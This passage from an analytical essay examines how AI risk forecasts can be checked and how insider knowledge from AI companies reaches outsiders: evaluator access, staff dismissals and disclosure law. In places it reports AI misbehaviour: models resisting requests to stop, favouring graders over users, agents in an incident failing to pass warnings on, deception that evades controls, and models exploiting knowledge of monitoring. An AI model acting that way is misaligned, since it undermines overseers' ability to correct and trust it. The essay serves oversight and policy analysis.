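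The weights can also be unstable. If Ana and Ben had answered 40 questions and each kept the same proportion of hits and misses, Ana's weight would have risen from 74% to 96%, because 40 questions give stronger evidence that Ben is miscalibrated. But neither would have become better or worse at forecasting, and a decision-maker might not want to ignore Ben almost completely.

The other worry is that the test questions may not resemble the real one. Cooke's method would probably have done little to resolve the disagreement in the existential-risk tournament. Short-range accuracy there was unrelated to people's views about 2100, so weighting by accuracy would have left the combined estimate of extinction risk roughly unchanged.

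### Test questions about deployed AI

The method looks more promising for claims about systems already in use, where answers exist or soon will. Suitable test questions might include these:

- Out of 1,000 runs in a published test, in how many will a named model carry on working after a request to stop?
- By how many points will three months on a chronological feed change how warmly users feel towards the other party?
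- In one week of a company's logs, what percentage of coding-agent sessions ended because a person stopped the agent?
- By what percentage will AI tools change the time developers take on a set of tasks?

METR's 2025 trial would have made a good question of the last kind. A developer who gave a 90% range of 5% to 45% time saved would have missed the result, and so would many of the experts.

A company could supply 20 such figures from its logs in an afternoon. Somebody outside the company should choose the questions before anyone looks up the answers, or staff might pick figures that colleagues already know. Anyone with access to the logs would have to skip those questions, because their score would measure access rather than judgment. The method is also a poor way to check a training premise, because the company's records can usually settle it.

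Each type of claim would also need its own test, because a feed engineer might predict clicks very well and polarization badly, and an overall score would hide the difference. The extrapolation premise has no good test questions. Questions about the next model are the nearest substitute, but the tournament gives little reason to think that people who answer those well can also forecast the distant future.

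### Mapping arguments and pricing scenarios

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the points of disagreement without bringing the participants together. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. The software extracted 1,943 conclusions and sorted the premises behind them into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causes and values. It then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises on which they contradicted each other.

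On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes and 26% were about forecasts. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, nearly half of the disagreements were about forecasts. The adversarial collaboration also found that values were not the main source of disagreement.

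Facts about present systems may still matter even when the method finds no disagreement about them. It finds a factual disagreement only when two people contradict each other, and people often share a false belief. While janus and dozens of contacts all assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, the software would have found no disagreement about it. Podcast guests discussing AI in general also have little occasion to argue about how a company trained a particular model.

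Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, so the software seems to summarise what people said reliably. But Koçak and colleagues did not measure whether reading such a map makes anyone's forecasts more accurate, and the adversarial collaboration suggests that knowing exactly where two people disagree may not bring their views much closer together.

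*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The US Treasury already asks insurers for something similar. In one exercise, it described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta and asked each company to estimate its losses.

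Risk estimates based only on past events leave out whatever hasn't happened yet. Suppose AI failures costing $20 million each have occurred once every two years, an average of $10 million a year. An underwriter then judges that an imagined failure costing $10 billion has a 1 in 200 chance each year. That adds $50 million a year, so the estimate from past events left out five sixths of the total. The same procedure can reduce exaggerated fears, because someone has to specify each step of a scenario before an underwriter can price it, and some scenarios will look very unlikely once the steps are specified.

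Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model in which, under certain assumptions, the process gives better estimates than history alone. They want the two teams to stay independent. This makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it likely. But the result depends heavily on the underwriter's estimate of 1 in 200. If the true figure is 1 in 20,000, the imagined failure adds only half a million dollars a year. Underwriters have long records of fires and car crashes but none of AI catastrophes, so they would first need to show that they can predict the smaller AI losses companies are already reporting.

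## How inside knowledge reaches outsiders

Underwriters can't price AI failures without records of earlier ones, and companies hold most of those records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest official survey of the field, with over 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to CADE Project's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report found that developers often keep key information proprietary and that tests before release don't always predict how a system behaves in real use. This secrecy is more serious when published test scores don't show how a system treats its customers, because outsiders then need usage records, which companies rarely share.

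Inside knowledge gets out by at least eight routes:

| Channel | Who controls what comes out | How soon | Who can check it | Premise it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks by staff | The speaker, within contracts and fear of dismissal | Hours to years | Mostly other insiders | Training |
| Company documents | The company | Usually at release | Outsiders, where they can test the product | Training |
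| Published code | The company | When it chooses | Anyone, if the code is complete | Training |
| Joint research | The company controls access, researchers the conclusions | Months to years | Few people without the data | Mechanism and short-run effects |
| Evaluators with inside access | The company sets the scope and may redact | Weeks to months | The evaluators | Training and mechanism |
| Audits | Whoever sets the standard, and the company | On a schedule | The auditor | Whether the company follows its own rules |
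| Incident reports | The company, the victim or an investigator | Days to months | Victims and investigators | Mechanism |
| Protected disclosure | The employee, then the authorities | Unpredictable | Authorities that can demand documents | Training |

No channel can settle the extrapolation premise, which concerns systems that don't exist yet.

### Staff, and three dismissals at OpenAI

A former engineer can correct a mistake on a forum the same afternoon it's posted, without asking permission. Current staff have more recent knowledge but also more to lose, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 drew attention to how much they risk by sharing it.

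On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that studied the agents' behaviour.

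According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

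Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor, and say the article about it damaged their own work. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, senior people knew about this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case seems to have had nothing to do with METR. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

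Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation while this one was under way. If so, both accounts could be partly true, since a person can follow a team's working norms and still break a rule that somebody else thinks is clear.

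Outsiders don't know which rules OpenAI believes the three broke, what information went to whom, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed Korbak for his contact with METR alone. The company has not published its investigation. The dismissed researchers know their own conduct but may not know everything the company considered, and both sides have an interest in which account people believe.

Korbak and colleagues also worry that the dismissals have made people they used to work with afraid to disagree openly. They are in a good position to hear about this, but they have published no evidence that staff now say less, and nobody has surveyed the people who remain. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives were concerned enough to ask OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

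As with janus's contacts, silence is reassuring only if people would have spoken up. Suppose ten employees would know of any serious fault, and each would have a 20% chance of mentioning it to somebody outside. Hearing nothing then favours there being no fault by a likelihood ratio of about 9. If a few firings cut that chance to 5%, the ratio falls to 1.7. This also hurts a company with nothing to hide, because its employees' silence now gives outsiders little reassurance.

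The letter's signatories worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much more limited access. Five weeks later OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, so they were wrong about the first possibility. Their worry about access looks better founded, though nobody has shown that the dismissals caused any reduction in it.

### Documents and code

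Company documents can settle a premise about how a model was trained, as OpenAI's model index did for text-davinci-002. They can also be true but too general to be of much use. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. OpenAI's documentation for o3 and o4-mini says that the data included public information, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Most large AI companies could write the same sentence, so readers should learn little from it about what a particular company collected.

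Admissions of failure are more useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned. The account supports the International AI Safety Report's point about tests, even though OpenAI would presumably have preferred its tests to work.

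For catastrophic risks, the main documents are safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will identify and limit such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them for the nonprofit SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without inventing new practices.

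The companies scored lowest in the areas that matter most to someone checking a threat model. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unidentified risks. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Some companies had also weakened commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

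A company's risk model is its account of how a capability would lead to harm, and ideally an outsider would validate it. Risk modelling was part of the risk identification score, which had a median of 16%, so most companies seem to have committed to little that an outsider could validate. Real outside validation is probably rarer still. Independent challenge inside the companies was also scarce, since seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The frameworks date from 2025 or earlier, and some have probably changed.

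Code is harder to fudge than a policy document, but only if it is complete. Readers of X's feed code had to wait almost seven months for the weights that determined what the ranking formula favoured.

### Research with the company

A joint study can test the mechanism premise with data and models that outsiders could not get on their own. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, lists several studies that the group carried out with OpenAI. One found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. This result is awkward for OpenAI, so working with a company doesn't rule out unflattering findings.

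Even when a company works with outside researchers, it knows more about its system than the readers of their papers do. The dispute over Meta's election study arose because Facebook's feed changed during the experiment and the published papers didn't mention it. An independent researcher can write an honest paper and still omit an important fact that a feed engineer would have mentioned.

### Evaluators inside the building

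OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to test abilities such as deception and hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The Hugging Face case supports both points. The agents first exchanged messages during training, and no test of the model could have revealed the failure to pass warnings to the right managers.

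In mid-October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its internal systems. On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a fast turnaround compared with academic work.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics told NPR that the terms fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find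 your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a few models, including their raw reasoning, along with selected internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

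OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact confidential material, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For example, an internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so the second restriction would have kept the public from learning what an assessment of that model had found. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still have seen the findings, because it receives the complete report.

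Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

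Readers may find such a refusal hard to interpret. Suppose they think an employee's claim is as likely to be true as false, and that OpenAI would decline to confirm 60% of true claims and all false ones. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, so the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to about 38%. A suspicious reader would probably take the same refusal as a sign of a cover-up and become more confident that the claim is true. Nobody can judge how much a particular refusal means without knowing how often OpenAI refuses to confirm true claims.

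METR's first assessment seems the most promising way to settle a premise about training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples from different stages of training and records from the monitoring system. In its earlier investigation of the break-in, METR had to leave aside how training produced the agents' behaviour. Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It could improve the models without outsiders learning much.

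By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over their arrangement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterization. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whose reading of the agreement is correct, but they know about the disagreement while the work is still going on, which is an advantage of letting evaluators discuss their own conditions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their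 findings little weight.

### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. When a company releases a new model, it must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to involve any. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

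Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face agents' behavior qualifies, because it happened in a test that wasn't designed to provoke it. The state doesn't have to release the reports, but from 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary.

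The Act's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The Act doesn't protect someone for talking to a journalist or an outside evaluator, and Korbak and colleagues don't claim its protection in their letter. An engineer worried that a chatbot flatters vulnerable users would probably have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. That law covers suspected legal violations, and much of what worries such engineers may be legal.

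The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission's powers to enforce it began on August 2, 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI. Companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

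EU whistleblower law is broader than California's. The EU's 2019 directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. People may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. If a company then dismisses them, it must prove it had another reason. It is less clear how much this helps an engineer in San Francisco.

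Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessments as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord, but the assessors mostly investigate open questions and don't certify compliance.

Most of these rules move information from companies to officials or outside evaluators. Someone arguing on a forum gets the published framework and perhaps a short summary, and has to trust that officials who saw more would have acted on what they saw.

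### Confidentiality and access

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Attackers could use an unrepaired security flaw or a detailed description of a monitoring system, and the models being monitored might use that description too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them, as is normal in computer security. Chat logs contain things that people have told nobody else. A training method may have been expensive to develop, and rivals would copy it.

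However, these are stronger reasons against publishing than against letting a vetted outsider look. An evaluator working on the company's own computers can count worrying conversations without taking any away. Each extra person adds some risk of a leak, which is why OpenAI screens Transluce's staff. But a large company already trusts many employees with the same systems, and half a dozen outsiders who have signed agreements seem unlikely to change that risk much.

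The case for giving outsiders access is strongest where the company's interests differ from the public's. A company has much less reason to look for faults that keep customers coming back than for faults that would drive them away. It can also call an embarrassing fact confidential. Apollo's terms forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but the rule can be enforced only if someone other than OpenAI judges the reason for a redaction. The board committee that receives Transluce's full report could do that, if its members have the time and expertise.

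### Whether any channel improves accuracy

Aviation has decades of experience getting insiders to report problems. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly on the approach, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its pilots, but the warning had not reached the pilots at TWA.

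The US aviation regulator started a reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The reports have revealed many hazards. Flying has become much safer since then, but better engines, navigation and collision warnings arrived over the same years, so we can't tell from the trend how much the reports contributed.

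The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because pilots choose whether to send them. NASA tried to measure that directly with a survey that included more than 20,000 interviews with airline pilots between 2001 and 2004. In 2007 it refused to give the Associated Press the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines. After protests, it released an edited version, which made it possible for outsiders on a National Research Council panel to find serious problems in the survey's questions and data.

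There is no direct evidence that any channel for sharing inside knowledge about AI makes outsiders better calibrated. OpenAI's model index and ExploitGym's public code each corrected a particular false claim, but that is little evidence that people's judgment improved in general. METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasts within days, but it will be a while before anyone knows whether the changes made them more accurate.

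Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could write 40 questions about a deployed system, with answers the company can look up, and ask 200 outsiders for probabilities. Half would then read an evaluator's full report and half the company's own summary, and everyone would answer again. If the report improved Brier scores more than the summary did on questions the report didn't directly answer, its readers would have learned something about the system beyond the facts it stated. The reports by Apollo and Transluce should be suitable, if OpenAI leaves enough in them.
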